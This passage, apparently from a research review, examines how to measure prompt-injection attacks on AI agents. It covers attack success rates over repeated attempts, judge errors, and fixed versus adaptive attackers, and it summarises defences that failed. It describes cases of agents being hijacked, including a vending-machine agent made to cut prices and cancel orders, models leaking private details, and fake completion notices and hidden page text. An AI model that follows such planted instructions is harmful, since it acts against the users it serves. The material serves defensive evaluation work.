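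OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on its own copy of a published test of indirect prompt injection. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts or how much time each side had, so GPT-Red may have done better partly because it made more attempts.

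GPT-Red also attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed the attack on a simulation and then used it on the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50 too, and cancelling another customer's order. This is the two-stage attack that MUZZLE's threat model assumes, although the target wasn't a web agent.

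OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, in which the attacker addresses the model, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. This result doesn't measure how well a web agent resists indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text for the model to find, such as a comment on a web page. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97% on several indirect injection benchmarks covering developer tools and browsing, but it gives no earlier scores for them, so the improvement on web pages is unclear.

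GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the figure may not hold for other attackers. Outsiders can't repeat these tests because OpenAI has released neither GPT-Red nor the details of its training, but they can test Sol with other attackers. Yin and colleagues' attack model, which was trained against targets up to GPT-5.6 Terra but not against Sol, succeeded on Sol in 7.3% of AgentDyn cases within ten attempts.

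## Counting attempts and deciding what is a success

An attack success rate can change even when the agent's vulnerability doesn't, because the rate also depends on the number of attempts, the definition of success, the method of checking for it, the attacker's computing budget and what the attacker knows about the user. OpenAI didn't report the number of attempts when it compared GPT-Red with human testers.

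### From one attempt to a hundred

Suppose an attack on scenario i succeeds with probability pᵢ each time the tester runs it. The ASR per attempt is the average of pᵢ over all scenarios. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k,

and ASR@k is the average of this chance over all scenarios.

Agents with the same ASR per attempt can have very different values of ASR@k. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success in every scenario, 100 attempts per scenario break about 63% of the scenarios. If the chance is 10% in one scenario out of ten and zero in the rest, the ASR per attempt is still 1%, but 100 attempts per scenario break only about 10% of them.

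Real agents probably fall between these two cases. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), which deals with jailbreaks, assumes that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean is α / (α + β), and the expected share of scenarios still unbroken after N attempts is

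Γ(α + β) · Γ(β + N) / [ Γ(β) · Γ(α + β + N) ],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N this share shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). At a given mean, a smaller α puts more scenarios close to zero. With α = 1, doubling an already large number of attempts halves the unbroken share. With α = 0.1, doubling reduces it by only about 7%. The table applies these formulas to four imaginary agents.

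| Chance of success per attempt | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every scenario | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| Beta, α = 1, β = 99 | 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% |
| Beta, α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 1% | 7.0% | 21.7% |
| 10% in one scenario in ten, zero elsewhere | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |

The four agents' results still look fairly similar after ten attempts, so a ten-attempt test is a poor basis for predicting their results after a hundred.

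CAISI used AgentDojo to test a tool-using agent powered by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It ran attacks for five attacker goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25. If every scenario had had a 57% chance per attempt, 25 attempts would have broken practically all of them, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

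The spread can also change while the average stays the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests from Llama 2 chat models, and repeated this under 49 sampling settings. These settings included temperature, which controls how random the output is. The success rate for a single answer stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature across the whole range, because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A web agent's sampling settings could affect its ASR@k in the same way.

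### Persistence and adaptation

Comparisons of fixed and adaptive attacks often give the fixed payload one run and the adaptive attacker hundreds. The adaptive attacker then benefits from both feedback and extra attempts, and the gap between the success rates doesn't show how much each contributed. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a similar comparison in jailbreaking, where one method's 89% success rate counted the best of 392 answers per request, while its rival's 31% counted a single answer. If each answer to a request has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers is 98%.

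The remedy is to give the non-adaptive attack equally many attempts. The tester can repeat one payload k times, which measures how much the agent's own randomness helps the attacker. Or the tester can have the attack model write k different payloads without seeing any results, which adds the benefit of variety. Whatever the adaptive attack achieves beyond the second control is due to feedback. Its chance of breaking a scenario within k attempts is

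1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − p_k),

where pⱼ is the chance that attempt j succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. Feedback is useful only if it raises these later chances above what another blind attempt would have had.

Repeating a harmful request unchanged can produce many successes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama 2 fifty harmful requests without any attack. None succeeded with one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request, a judge model found at least one success for half of them. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified requests to the same model 50 times each at a high temperature and got a success rate of 83%. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about as many attempts, though it used a different judge.

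SIR without lessons is a good control because it had as many attempts as the full version. Xiong and colleagues ran RedTeamCUA's fixed template only once per case. Repeating it would have been a worthwhile control too, since repeating attacks raised the success rate from 57% to 80% in CAISI's tests.

Changing the number of answers each attack is allowed can reverse their ranking. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a jailbreak that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded in 64% of cases with up to 25 answers, while a science-fiction template succeeded in 32% with one. When both were allowed up to five, the template succeeded in 66% of cases and rewriting in 16%. The number of answers may not explain the whole reversal, since rewriting was also reduced from five lines of search to one.

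Plotting ASR against the number of attempts keeps the result from depending on one arbitrary budget. For a fixed payload, the tester can calculate the curve from one batch of runs. If c of n runs on a scenario succeeded, the chance that k runs drawn from that batch include at least one success is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, two successes in 25 runs give an estimated 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. For an adaptive attack, the order of the runs matters, so the tester has to record which attempt first succeeded in each scenario.

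### Deciding that an attack worked

In WASP, the attack success rate for o1 differs by 69 percentage points depending on whether partial or end-to-end success is counted. SIR's stricter rule counts an attack as successful only if the agent also completes the user's task. This excluded few attacks, because the agent completed the task in at least 87.5% of the cases where it reached the attacker's goal. The rule suits an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, but an attacker who needs to steal a password only once can succeed even if the user's task fails.

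A state check detects only what its programmer anticipated, and it can go out of date. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, initially counted two successes in 158 browser runs. Both came from a banking task whose correct answer had changed during the experiment, so Saban excluded that task. The exclusion was reasonable, but it reduced the success rate to zero, so readers need both counts.

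Some attack goals need a judge model to decide whether they were met. IPI Arena, a set of 41 published injection scenarios for tool-using, coding and computer-use agents, uses a program to check for the harmful tool call. In many scenarios, a judge model also checks whether the agent hid the injection and the harmful action from the user. Damianakis and Psounis explain that a scenario counts as broken only if every check passes.

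A judge model's mistakes can distort comparisons between agents. If α now stands for the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(true positive rate) · α + (false positive rate) · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge misses more successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

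False alarms also accumulate over attempts. If a judge wrongly reports success in 1% of failed runs, and these errors are independent, it will mark about 63% of scenarios as broken within 100 attempts even if no attack works. An adaptive attacker can make this worse by favouring payloads that fool the judge. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend separating the final evaluation from the judge that guides the attack. When a state check is available, it can do the final scoring.

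### Agents that lack the skill

Even a perfect success check can't show whether an agent resisted an attack or was simply unable to carry it out. AgentDojo's control, in which the user asks for the attacker's goal directly, helps distinguish the two, but it needs repeated runs. An agent that completes a difficult goal once in twenty tries may fail a single control run and still carry out the goal for an attacker who has a hundred attempts. Damianakis and Psounis gave each goal 50 direct runs and used the share of goals that the agent completed at least once as a rough ceiling for ASR.

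Lack of skill can also make an agent look more vulnerable than it is. In Saban's tests, GPT-4o completed none of the multi-step browser tasks, even without an attack. Its one apparent security failure in six runs came from a false notice that the task was already done. The attack was meant to stop the agent from finishing, but the agent would have failed to finish anyway.

One answer is to count only the runs in which the agent can do the user's task. Saban did this for one set of attacks on two newer models, and the result went from 0 successes in 40 runs to 0 in 28. The smaller sample is more relevant but weaker evidence, because it is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 12.3%, compared with 8.8% for the full 40 runs.

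### Reading a zero

These limits follow from a short calculation. Saban's main result, after the exclusion, was 0 successes in 140 multi-step runs. If the true chance per run is p and the runs are independent, the probability of 140 failures is (1 − p)^140. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to put limits on a proportion, takes as its upper limit the value of p at which this probability drops to 2.5%:

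p = 1 − 0.025^(1/140) ≈ 2.6%.

The calculation uses 2.5% because a 95% interval normally leaves half of the remaining 5% on each side. A tester who wants only an upper limit can use the full 5%, which gives a limit of 2.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives almost the same limit.

If each attempt had a 2.6% chance of success in every scenario, 100 independent attempts per scenario would break about 93% of the scenarios. ASR@100 can therefore be high even if single attempts at many scenarios all fail.

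The limit is also too low if the runs aren't independent. Runs that share a task or a payload template tend to succeed or fail together. If 140 runs contained only as much information as 20 independent ones, the upper limit would be 16.8%. The calculation covers only the mix of tasks, attacks and models in the test, so an untested wording could succeed more often than the limit.

The unit of counting also matters in Saban's small automated search, which made up to five attempts for each pairing of a task and a starting payload. On each model, the search failed in all 50 runs and so in all ten pairings. Counting by run puts the upper limit on the success rate at 7.1%, but this assumes the runs are independent, which is doubtful when each attempt builds on the last. Counting by pairing puts it at 30.8%, the figure that applies to an attacker who keeps trying.

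### Equal attempts and equal cost

Attackers given the same number of attempts can use very different amounts of computation. Damianakis and Psounis measured the computing time per attempt on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. AutoPI used about 0.6 GPU-seconds and the attack model from *Climbing the Hill* about 1.8. PIMiner, which collects a library of attack strategies before the test, used about 14, because its attack model writes around ten thousand tokens per attempt. In their main comparison, they gave every attacker the same total computation, which allowed up to 529 attempts per scenario for AutoPI, 41 for the *Climbing the Hill* model and 32 for PIMiner.

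These budgets include training, so they depend on how long the attack model stays in use. Spreading the *Climbing the Hill* model's training over its attempts in these tests raised its compute use to at least 4.7 GPU-seconds per attempt. A company that used the same model for a year of tests could spread the training over many more attempts, and an equal-compute comparison would then allow the model a larger budget.

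Running the target can account for most of the cost of testing a web agent, as it did in SIR's desktop tests on Opus 4.6. In that case, methods that need no training may cost about the same when given the same number of attempts. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, where each run was much cheaper, the attacker accounted for a larger share of SIR's cost.

A count of attempts can also leave out some of the work, such as MUZZLE's single-step tests and the trial runs in which StepJack has another agent carry out its steps. Xiong and colleagues set MUZZLE, StepJack and SIR to ten rounds of optimisation per case but didn't match these additional model calls.

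### What the attacker knows

Damianakis and Psounis call AutoPI's setting deliberately permissive because its attack model is given the user's exact request, which an attacker on the open web rarely has. WASP's rates fell with a vaguer template, which shows that knowing the request can help a lot.

Whether the attacker knows the user's request also changes what the test measures. An attacker who knows it can choose the best payload for each scenario, while one who doesn't must choose a single payload for all the requests that might come. If both choose from the same payloads, the informed attacker's average success rate can never be lower, so the two rates aren't comparable even when both attackers get the same number of attempts.

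A tester can estimate the second rate by developing attacks on some tasks and scoring them on others. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute did this by writing attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment. They tested the attacks on the remaining tasks, then in the other three environments. The attacks still worked well, which suggests that an attacker did not need to know the user's exact request to succeed against that agent.

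### Published guidance

Official guidance does not yet fully address adaptive testing. The most direct guidance, CAISI's advice on agent hijacking, recommends testing repeated attempts wherever an attacker could easily retry, and reporting results for each attacker goal as well as the average. CAISI's own average attack success rate of 57% combined goals as different as sending a harmless email and running a malicious program on the user's computer.

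The broader documents mostly concern other kinds of test. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft from NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, covers benchmarks for language models and agents and leaves other types of evaluation to later guidelines. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST warns that common analyses of benchmarks can confuse different notions of performance or misstate uncertainty. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, explicitly excludes red-teaming, even when automated.

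Research on jailbreaks offers more detailed recommendations, most of which also apply to web agents. Nguyen and colleagues ask testers to report how they define success, the limit on answers, the number of parallel searches, the stopping rule, and any use of other models and tools. They also ask for an unmodified baseline with the same budget as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues add that testers should report the judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack method. They found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and that the released code often omits the calculation. Other researchers can seldom correct an unfair comparison unless the testers kept a detailed record of individual attempts.

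## Fixed and adaptive attacks run against the same targets

Few researchers have run fixed and adaptive attacks on the same agent. SIR does so on desktop agents, and the main comparison on web agents is between MUZZLE and WASP's template. Most other evidence comes from tool-using agents, and some comes from models that only read and answer text. The adaptive attacker usually does better, but it often also has more attempts, earlier training or an easier set of goals.

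### MUZZLE and WASP's template in a browser

Syros and colleagues tested MUZZLE's payloads and WASP's fixed template ten times each on three sites in The Zoo. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the attacker's goal.

| Site | WASP's template | MUZZLE's payloads |
|---|---|---|
| Code hosting (Gitea) | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Forum | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Classified ads | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
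| All three | 6 of 30 (20.0%) | 26 of 30 (86.7%) |

The overall gap is too large to be luck. If the runs are independent, the 95% intervals are about 8% to 39% for the template and 69% to 96% for MUZZLE. On the classifieds site alone, the difference could easily be due to chance. The template surprisingly did best on that site, though Evtimov and colleagues had written it for a code-hosting site and a forum.

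The 86.7% overstates how often MUZZLE succeeds, because Syros and colleagues chose goals for which it had already completed an attack. The figure measures how reliably MUZZLE's payloads work on goals it can achieve. WASP's template would probably also have had a higher rate if they had chosen goals it had already achieved.

MUZZLE's discovery runs give a better idea of its chance of breaking a new scenario. Against GPT-4o with the BrowserUse scaffold, it diverted the agent in 43 of 55 runs and completed the attack in 18 (33%), even with retries. Each goal had five runs, and the most successful goal on each of the three sites worked in two, four and three of them, or 60% overall. The comparison with WASP doesn't specify the goals or the target model, so it's unclear how much of the rise to 86.7% comes from the choice of goals.

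The discovery rate also depends on the target. On the forum, MUZZLE completed 7 of 15 attacks against GPT-4o, 9 against Qwen3-VL-32B and 10 against GPT-4.1. It diverted GPT-4o most often, but GPT-4o sometimes returned to the user's task before finishing the attack. The other two models finished every attack they started. On Gitea, MUZZLE completed 3 of 15 attacks against GPT-4o with BrowserUse and 7 with Agent-E. Agent-E uses one model to plan and another to operate the browser. The planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so it can't detect that the other model has started following the attacker's instructions.

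Across all these experiments, 44 of 100 discovery runs ended in a completed attack. Syros and colleagues report this as 44 distinct attacks, but the total includes repeated successes on the same goal and target.

None of the agents had a dedicated defence against injection, so the comparison with WASP doesn't show whether the gap would be as large on a protected agent. The comparison also leaves out where the template was placed on each site. Placement probably doesn't fully explain the gap on Gitea, since the template failed in all five runs of the earlier test that put it in the location MUZZLE had chosen.

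### AgentDojo at equal computing cost

Damianakis and Psounis compared more attackers and controlled their costs, but they tested tool-using agents rather than web agents. Their main target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model with no added defence, which they attacked in AgentDojo's 949 scenarios. Checks of the environment's state determined whether each attack succeeded.

The fixed attack was AgentDojo's "important message" template, tried once per scenario. AutoPI starts with the same template. The table shows AutoPI's full sweep with refinement, a sweep without refinement that uses less compute, and a version that only keeps refining the template. Compute is relative to the full sweep and includes any training.

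| Attack | Attempts per scenario | Computing cost | Success, all scenarios | Success, without office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 1 | – | 10.4% | 24.6% |
| AutoPI, sweep only | up to 133 | 0.3 | 24.4% | 50.8% |
| AutoPI, sweep and refinement | up to 529 | 1.0 | 42.9% | 73.6% |
| PIMiner | up to 32 | 1.0 | 57.3% | 81.7% |
| AutoPI, refining the template | up to 601 | 0.75 | 68.2% | 86.9% |
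| Climbing the Hill | up to 41 | 1.0 | 84.1% | 96.9% |
| AutoDojo | 99 per injection point, then 5 replays | about 3 | not tested | 62.2% |

The last column leaves out AgentDojo's office environment, which AutoDojo doesn't support. That environment contains 560 of the scenarios and is the hardest for every attacker. Judging by the figures, the template worked in only about three of them, while the attack model from *Climbing the Hill* succeeded in 75.2%. A developer who ran only the template would have concluded that the agent was almost immune to attack there.

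Before the test, PIMiner had collected its strategies on the same benchmark and target model, AgentDojo and Qwen3.6-35B. The *Climbing the Hill* model had trained on a related benchmark against other targets. This preparation put both well ahead of the template on their first attempt at each scenario, before they could learn anything from it. PIMiner succeeded in 31.9% of cases and the *Climbing the Hill* model in 42.6%, compared with the template's 10.4%.

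The *Climbing the Hill* model also wrote all its payloads for a scenario before trying any of them, so its rise from 42.6% to 84.1% came from having more payloads. It had been trained with feedback from other models, but it received none from Qwen3.6-35B during the test. It was the most successful attacker in the table, although it adapted less during the test than AutoPI did.

Damianakis and Psounis also tried their attacks on the 41 scenarios of IPI Arena, again with Qwen3.6-35B. AgentDojo's template broke none of them, while AutoPI's sweep with refinement broke 14, the *Climbing the Hill* model 15 and PIMiner 16. PIMiner had collected strategies on 20 of the 41 scenarios. On the other 21, AutoPI broke ten, PIMiner nine and the *Climbing the Hill* model eight. The template came from another benchmark, so its failure here is weak evidence about fixed suites in general. Damianakis and Psounis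 didn't run IPI Arena's own attack strings, which are published for 28 of the scenarios.

### Variety and feedback

AutoPI's sweep helps separate the benefit of trying different attacks from the benefit of learning why they failed. The sweep alone, which uses no judge model to diagnose failures, raised the success rate from 10.4% with the template to 24.4%. Adding diagnosis and up to three revisions of each failed payload raised it to 42.9%.

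Variety therefore accounts for 14.0 of the 32.5 percentage points between the template and the full version. Feedback accounts for at most the other 18.5 points, since the full version also had four times as many attempts. Damianakis and Psounis didn't test 529 different payloads without diagnosis, a comparison that would have shown how much the extra attempts contributed.

The sweep also used some information about the target page, because AutoPI shows its attack model the document around the payload, taken from the record of the last run, so that the new text can match its style. On a public website, an attacker could get the same information by reading the page. The sweep is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a large fixed suite whose author had adapted every payload to the page and the user's task. Such a suite would have found more than twice as many weaknesses as the single template,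 but far fewer than the best attackers did.

Repeating the template would probably have helped little. In AutoPI's runs, Qwen3.6-35B always chose the most probable next token, so the same payload should usually produce the same result. The other attackers kept their own software's settings. If those settings made the target's answers more random, repeated attempts could have given those attackers some extra successes.

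### A small gap on Claude Haiku 5.5

Adaptive attacks had much less effect on Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust model from Anthropic. Damianakis and Psounis tested this model on 97 of the AgentDojo scenarios, one for each user task.

| Attack | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 1 | 4 of 97 |
| AutoPI, sweep only | up to 133 | 5 of 97 |
| PIMiner | 50 to 200 | 5 of 97 |
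| Climbing the Hill | up to 100 | 5 of 97 |
| AutoPI, sweep and refinement | up to 529 | 6 of 97 |
| AutoPI, refining the template | up to 601 | 6 of 97 |

AutoDojo ran on only 57 of these scenarios and broke four, the same number as the template. According to the paper's abstract, AutoPI's success rate is 20% to 50% higher than those of the other adaptive attackers. That means breaking six scenarios rather than five out of 97, or six rather than four out of 57. A difference of one or two successes could easily be chance, so the results don't reliably rank the attackers.

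AutoPI's sweep with refinement made about 44,500 agent runs and found two successful attacks on scenarios that the template hadn't broken. The template's score was therefore close to what these attackers could achieve at much greater expense. Haiku may still have weaknesses that they missed. AutoPI and PIMiner used Qwen3.6-35B to write their attacks, and the TAP experiments showed that a stronger attack model can find many more. Damianakis and Psounis also didn't give the attacks equal budgets on Haiku.

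### The first round and the next fourteen

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much an attacker gains from repeated rounds against the same model. Each of its 21 scenarios gives the target a role, such as assessing a supplier or drafting replies to support tickets, and lets the attacker write part of the target's input. The targets have no tools or browser. A program checks their written answers for signs of a successful attack, such as an inflated safety score or a leaked password.

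Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as attack model and target. Every pairing ran each scenario five times, for a total of 945 contests. The attack model could make up to 15 attempts per contest and was given its earlier attempts, the target's replies and the program's verdicts. The target had no memory of earlier attempts.

| Target | Broken in round 1 | Broken within 15 rounds |
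|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

In the abstract of the conference version, Jain and colleagues give slightly higher rates after 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. Success rates were still rising when the contests ended, so the paper's figures apply only to that number of rounds.

In the first round, the attack model writes a new payload for each scenario, so this round isn't a fixed suite. The table therefore compares one attempt with up to 15. For Gemini, the extra attempts could explain most of the rise. If every attempt in every scenario had the same chance as the first and the attempts were independent, 15 of them would break about 13% of contests, not far below the observed 16.8%. This estimate overstates the effect of repetition if some scenarios are harder than others.

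In a separate test on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues compared the usual attack model with a version that couldn't see its earlier attempts or the target's replies. Both had up to 15 attempts per contest. The usual version won 13 of 36 contests, and the other won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the target had approved a corrected version of the insecure code. Without them, the result is 11 to 0, which is still very unlikely to be luck.

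This is strong evidence that an attacker can benefit from the history of a contest, but it doesn't show which part of the history helped. Without access to its earlier payloads, an attack model may write nearly the same one fifteen times. Giving the model only those payloads, without the target's replies, would show how much of the gain came from avoiding repetition.

The choice of scenarios may also have increased the advantage of later rounds. Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. An attack that often worked immediately would not have served that purpose, so the low success rates in round 1 partly reflect the benchmark's design.

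The attack model made a large difference too. Across all three targets, Claude Opus 4.6 won 16.8% of contests as the attacker, Gemini 12.1% and GPT-5.4 5.4%. The scoring rule could also change which target looked safer. A broader rule that searched the whole answer for forbidden details raised the total number of successful attacks from 108 to 152. Successful attacks on Opus rose from 25 under the original rule to 48 under the broader one, while those on GPT-5.4 rose from 30 to 34.

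The targets' lack of memory also helped the attacker. In another test, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the target started afresh each round and in 17 of 54 when it remembered earlier rounds. Changing the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation lowered the number of successes against the target with memory to 8. A web agent that starts every task in a new session resembles the target without memory. An agent that keeps notes between tasks might notice repeated attempts, but these contests didn't test a browser.

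### Defences that passed fixed tests

Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the twelve, according to Damianakis and Psounis's summary. The rate was at least 95% against four injection defences, including Meta-SecAlign and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

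Some of this gap could come from other differences between the tests, because a developer's original evaluation may have used a different model, different tasks or fewer attempts. The comparison is more direct for prompt sandwiching and a similar defence, because their fixed and adaptive results both come from AgentDojo.

Shi and colleagues similarly found, while testing Google's Gemini models, that many defences that performed well on their fixed set of attacks failed after small changes to those attacks. They therefore built adaptive attacks designed to steal a private detail, such as a passport number, from a conversation. The user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation containing a payload meant to make the model send the detail to the attacker.

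Shi and colleagues tested each payload on 500 conversations that the attacker hadn't used to develop it. In every setting, at least one of three adaptive attacks found a payload that succeeded in over 70% of these conversations against a version of Gemini 2.0 without injection defences. TAP succeeded close to 100% of the time in nearly all settings. Its judge model's scores were unhelpful, so the researchers ranked failures by how closely the output resembled the function call the attacker wanted.

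Each rate is for a single payload used across all the test conversations. Shi and colleagues reported the payload that did best on those same conversations, but this probably inflated the rates only a little, because each attack produced fewer than 20 candidates. The test was also easier for the attacker because the user's request was the same in every conversation, the model always retrieved the payload, and the additional protections in the public version of Gemini were left out.

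Syros and colleagues tested nine detectors on web page injections that MUZZLE had found. The detectors' developers had reported nearly perfect results. Of 817 page records with an injection, DataSentinel caught 32.2%, and it flagged 5.5% of clean pages. Llama Guard 4 caught 14.3% with no false alarms. One detector caught 89.5% but flagged 98.2% of clean pages, which would make it useless in practice.

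MUZZLE hadn't adapted these payloads to the detectors, so the low detection rates have another cause. The surrounding page may have contributed, since Llama Guard 4 caught 59.5% of the payloads when it received them without the page. But DataSentinel did much worse without the page, catching 1.3%. Syros and colleagues didn't run WASP's template through the detectors, so the results don't show whether MUZZLE's payloads are harder to detect than fixed ones.

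Some defences withstand an adaptive attacker, at least within the budgets tested so far. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the target to distrust later text that contradicted the original task. Attacks that relied on false authority succeeded in 23 of 90 contests without the paragraph and in none with it. The paragraph had no effect on attempts to extract another user's password, which succeeded in 18 of 45 contests both with and without it.

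Restricting what an agent may do can also help. Damianakis and Psounis report that three defences of this kind, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, each held AutoDojo's adaptive attack to a success rate below 10% on AgentDojo. But in their own tests with Qwen3.6-35B, the defences lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

### What the gap depends on

Adaptive attacks succeeded at least as often as fixed ones in all the direct comparisons, but the gap varied greatly. It was about 74 percentage points for the *Climbing the Hill* model on Qwen3.6-35B and zero for AutoDojo on Claude Haiku 5.5. A developer therefore can't use a fixed suite's score to calculate how an agent would fare against an adaptive attacker.

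A large gap is also weak evidence about feedback unless the attackers had similar preparation and the same number of attempts. SIR's desktop tests come closest to meeting this condition in a browser. With equal attempts, keeping lessons from failures raised the success rate on all three models. Together with the contests in *Adaptive Adversaries*, these results make it likely that feedback has a real effect. *Climbing the Hill* shows that a well-trained attack model can do very well without feedback during the test.

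For web agents, the remaining uncertainty is mostly about the size of each effect. The comparison between MUZZLE and WASP changed the attack's wording, and perhaps its location, using goals that MUZZLE had already achieved. A fairer test would choose the goals beforehand and add two controls with the same number of attempts as the adaptive attack, one that repeats a template and one that uses new payloads written without feedback. With ten attempts on each of WASP's 84 cases, the adaptive attack and two controls would need up to 2,520 agent runs, or about 66 hours at ANGLER's average speed, plus the time to reset the sites.

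## Results on recent models trained to resist injection

AutoPI's full sweep broke only two more scenarios on Claude Haiku 5.5 than a single fixed template did, so training a model to resist injection may shrink the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. But that test used a tool-calling agent rather than a browser agent. Most of the evidence on recent models in a browser comes from Saban and from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Both cover Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the success rates of browser attacks on that model range from close to zero to 77%, depending largely on who wrote the attacks.

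### 793 runs with handwritten attacks

Saban tested whether attack techniques with high published success rates still work on current models when written by hand. The benchmark, CUA-Handcrafted, has eight small websites, including an HR portal, a bank, a shop and an email client. It has 24 multi-step tasks, such as filling in and submitting a leave request, and 56 attack templates that use hidden text, pop-ups, fake policy notices, altered form labels and similar tricks. Each template contains a marker, such as a web address or an employee number, and a program checks whether the agent types the marker or visits the address.

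Most of the 793 runs used older models.

| Tasks | Models | Runs | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o | 564 | 36 |
| Multi-step | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o | 71 | 1 |
| Multi-step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 158 | 2, both on a faulty task |

Nearly all the single-step successes came from notices claiming that the task was already complete, which made the agent stop early. On the newer models, no attack succeeded in the 140 runs that remain after excluding the faulty banking task, though four of those runs appear to have contained no attack. Forty of the runs used ten templates modelled on published attacks. These imitated RL-Hammer's polite tone, WASP's planted notes, MUZZLE's compliance requests and the persuasive buttons of TRAP, a benchmark of persuasion attacks on web agents. There is little evidence on each technique; for MUZZLE, Saban cites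 two runs of one template.

Saban also varied the agent's operating instructions. One version had no safety guidance, a permissive one told the agent to follow any notices it saw on the page, and the strictest described all page content as untrusted. Sonnet 4.6 completed its task in all 24 runs, and no attack succeeded. Sonnet 4 did equally well in another 24 runs, except that under the permissive instructions it once copied the format a fake HR notice asked for, but with placeholder X's instead of the employee number.

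Saban concludes that the resistance is in the model's weights and doesn't depend on the prompt. That is plausible for the two Claude models, but Saban didn't run this test on GPT-5.4, and each model had only about six runs per prompt. The conclusion also covers only attacks that fail even when the prompt has no safety guidance. Against WASP's stronger template, a warning prompt roughly halved how often GPT-4o started on the attacker's goal.

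The results on Sonnet 4 raise a more serious doubt, because Saban's multi-step attacks failed in all 95 runs on this older model even though it has known weaknesses. RL-Hammer succeeded against it in 77% of cases in a tool-calling test, and in a 2025 browser test Anthropic measured a 13.8% success rate for the injections that Sonnet 4 encountered, the same as for Sonnet 4.5. Saban's attacks also failed in 158 further runs, outside the main 793, in which the program switched to more elaborate templates whenever the agent resisted. Even a perfect score for Sonnet 4.6 would therefore be no evidence that newer training made it safer.

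Saban had more success with attack material that other researchers had published. VPI-Bench is a public collection of injections that an agent reads from screenshots. Saban ran 25 of its cases on each of the two newer models, and each model began pursuing the attacker's goal in three of them. Across both models, pop-ups worked in one of 30 runs, and text in emails and chat messages worked in five of 20. In nearly all of these six runs, the agent went to the site where the attacker wanted the data but a real login page stopped it, so they are partial successes. Saban points out that an attacker with a fake login page might have got further.

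### Whether optimised wording explains the older rates

Saban lists published success rates of 42% to 98% and attributes much of the gap between those rates and 0% to reinforcement learning. According to Saban, a trained attack model finds wording unlike anything in the target's safety training, while a handwritten imitation resembles attacks that developers already train against.

To test the idea, Saban ran the small automated search that failed in all 100 runs. The search appends 5 to 30 random tokens to a handwritten template. If the attack fails, the search changes about half of the tokens and tries again, up to five times for each task-template pair. The code comes from AutoInject's public release, where it serves as a low-compute baseline for the trained attack model.

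This search scored each attempt 1 if the agent followed the injection and 0 if not, and it stopped at the first success. Every earlier score was 0, so the search had no feedback to show which tokens worked better. In effect, it made up to five random guesses per pairing, at a total cost of about $10. AutoInject's trained attack model had many more attempts and a second model to rank the failures.

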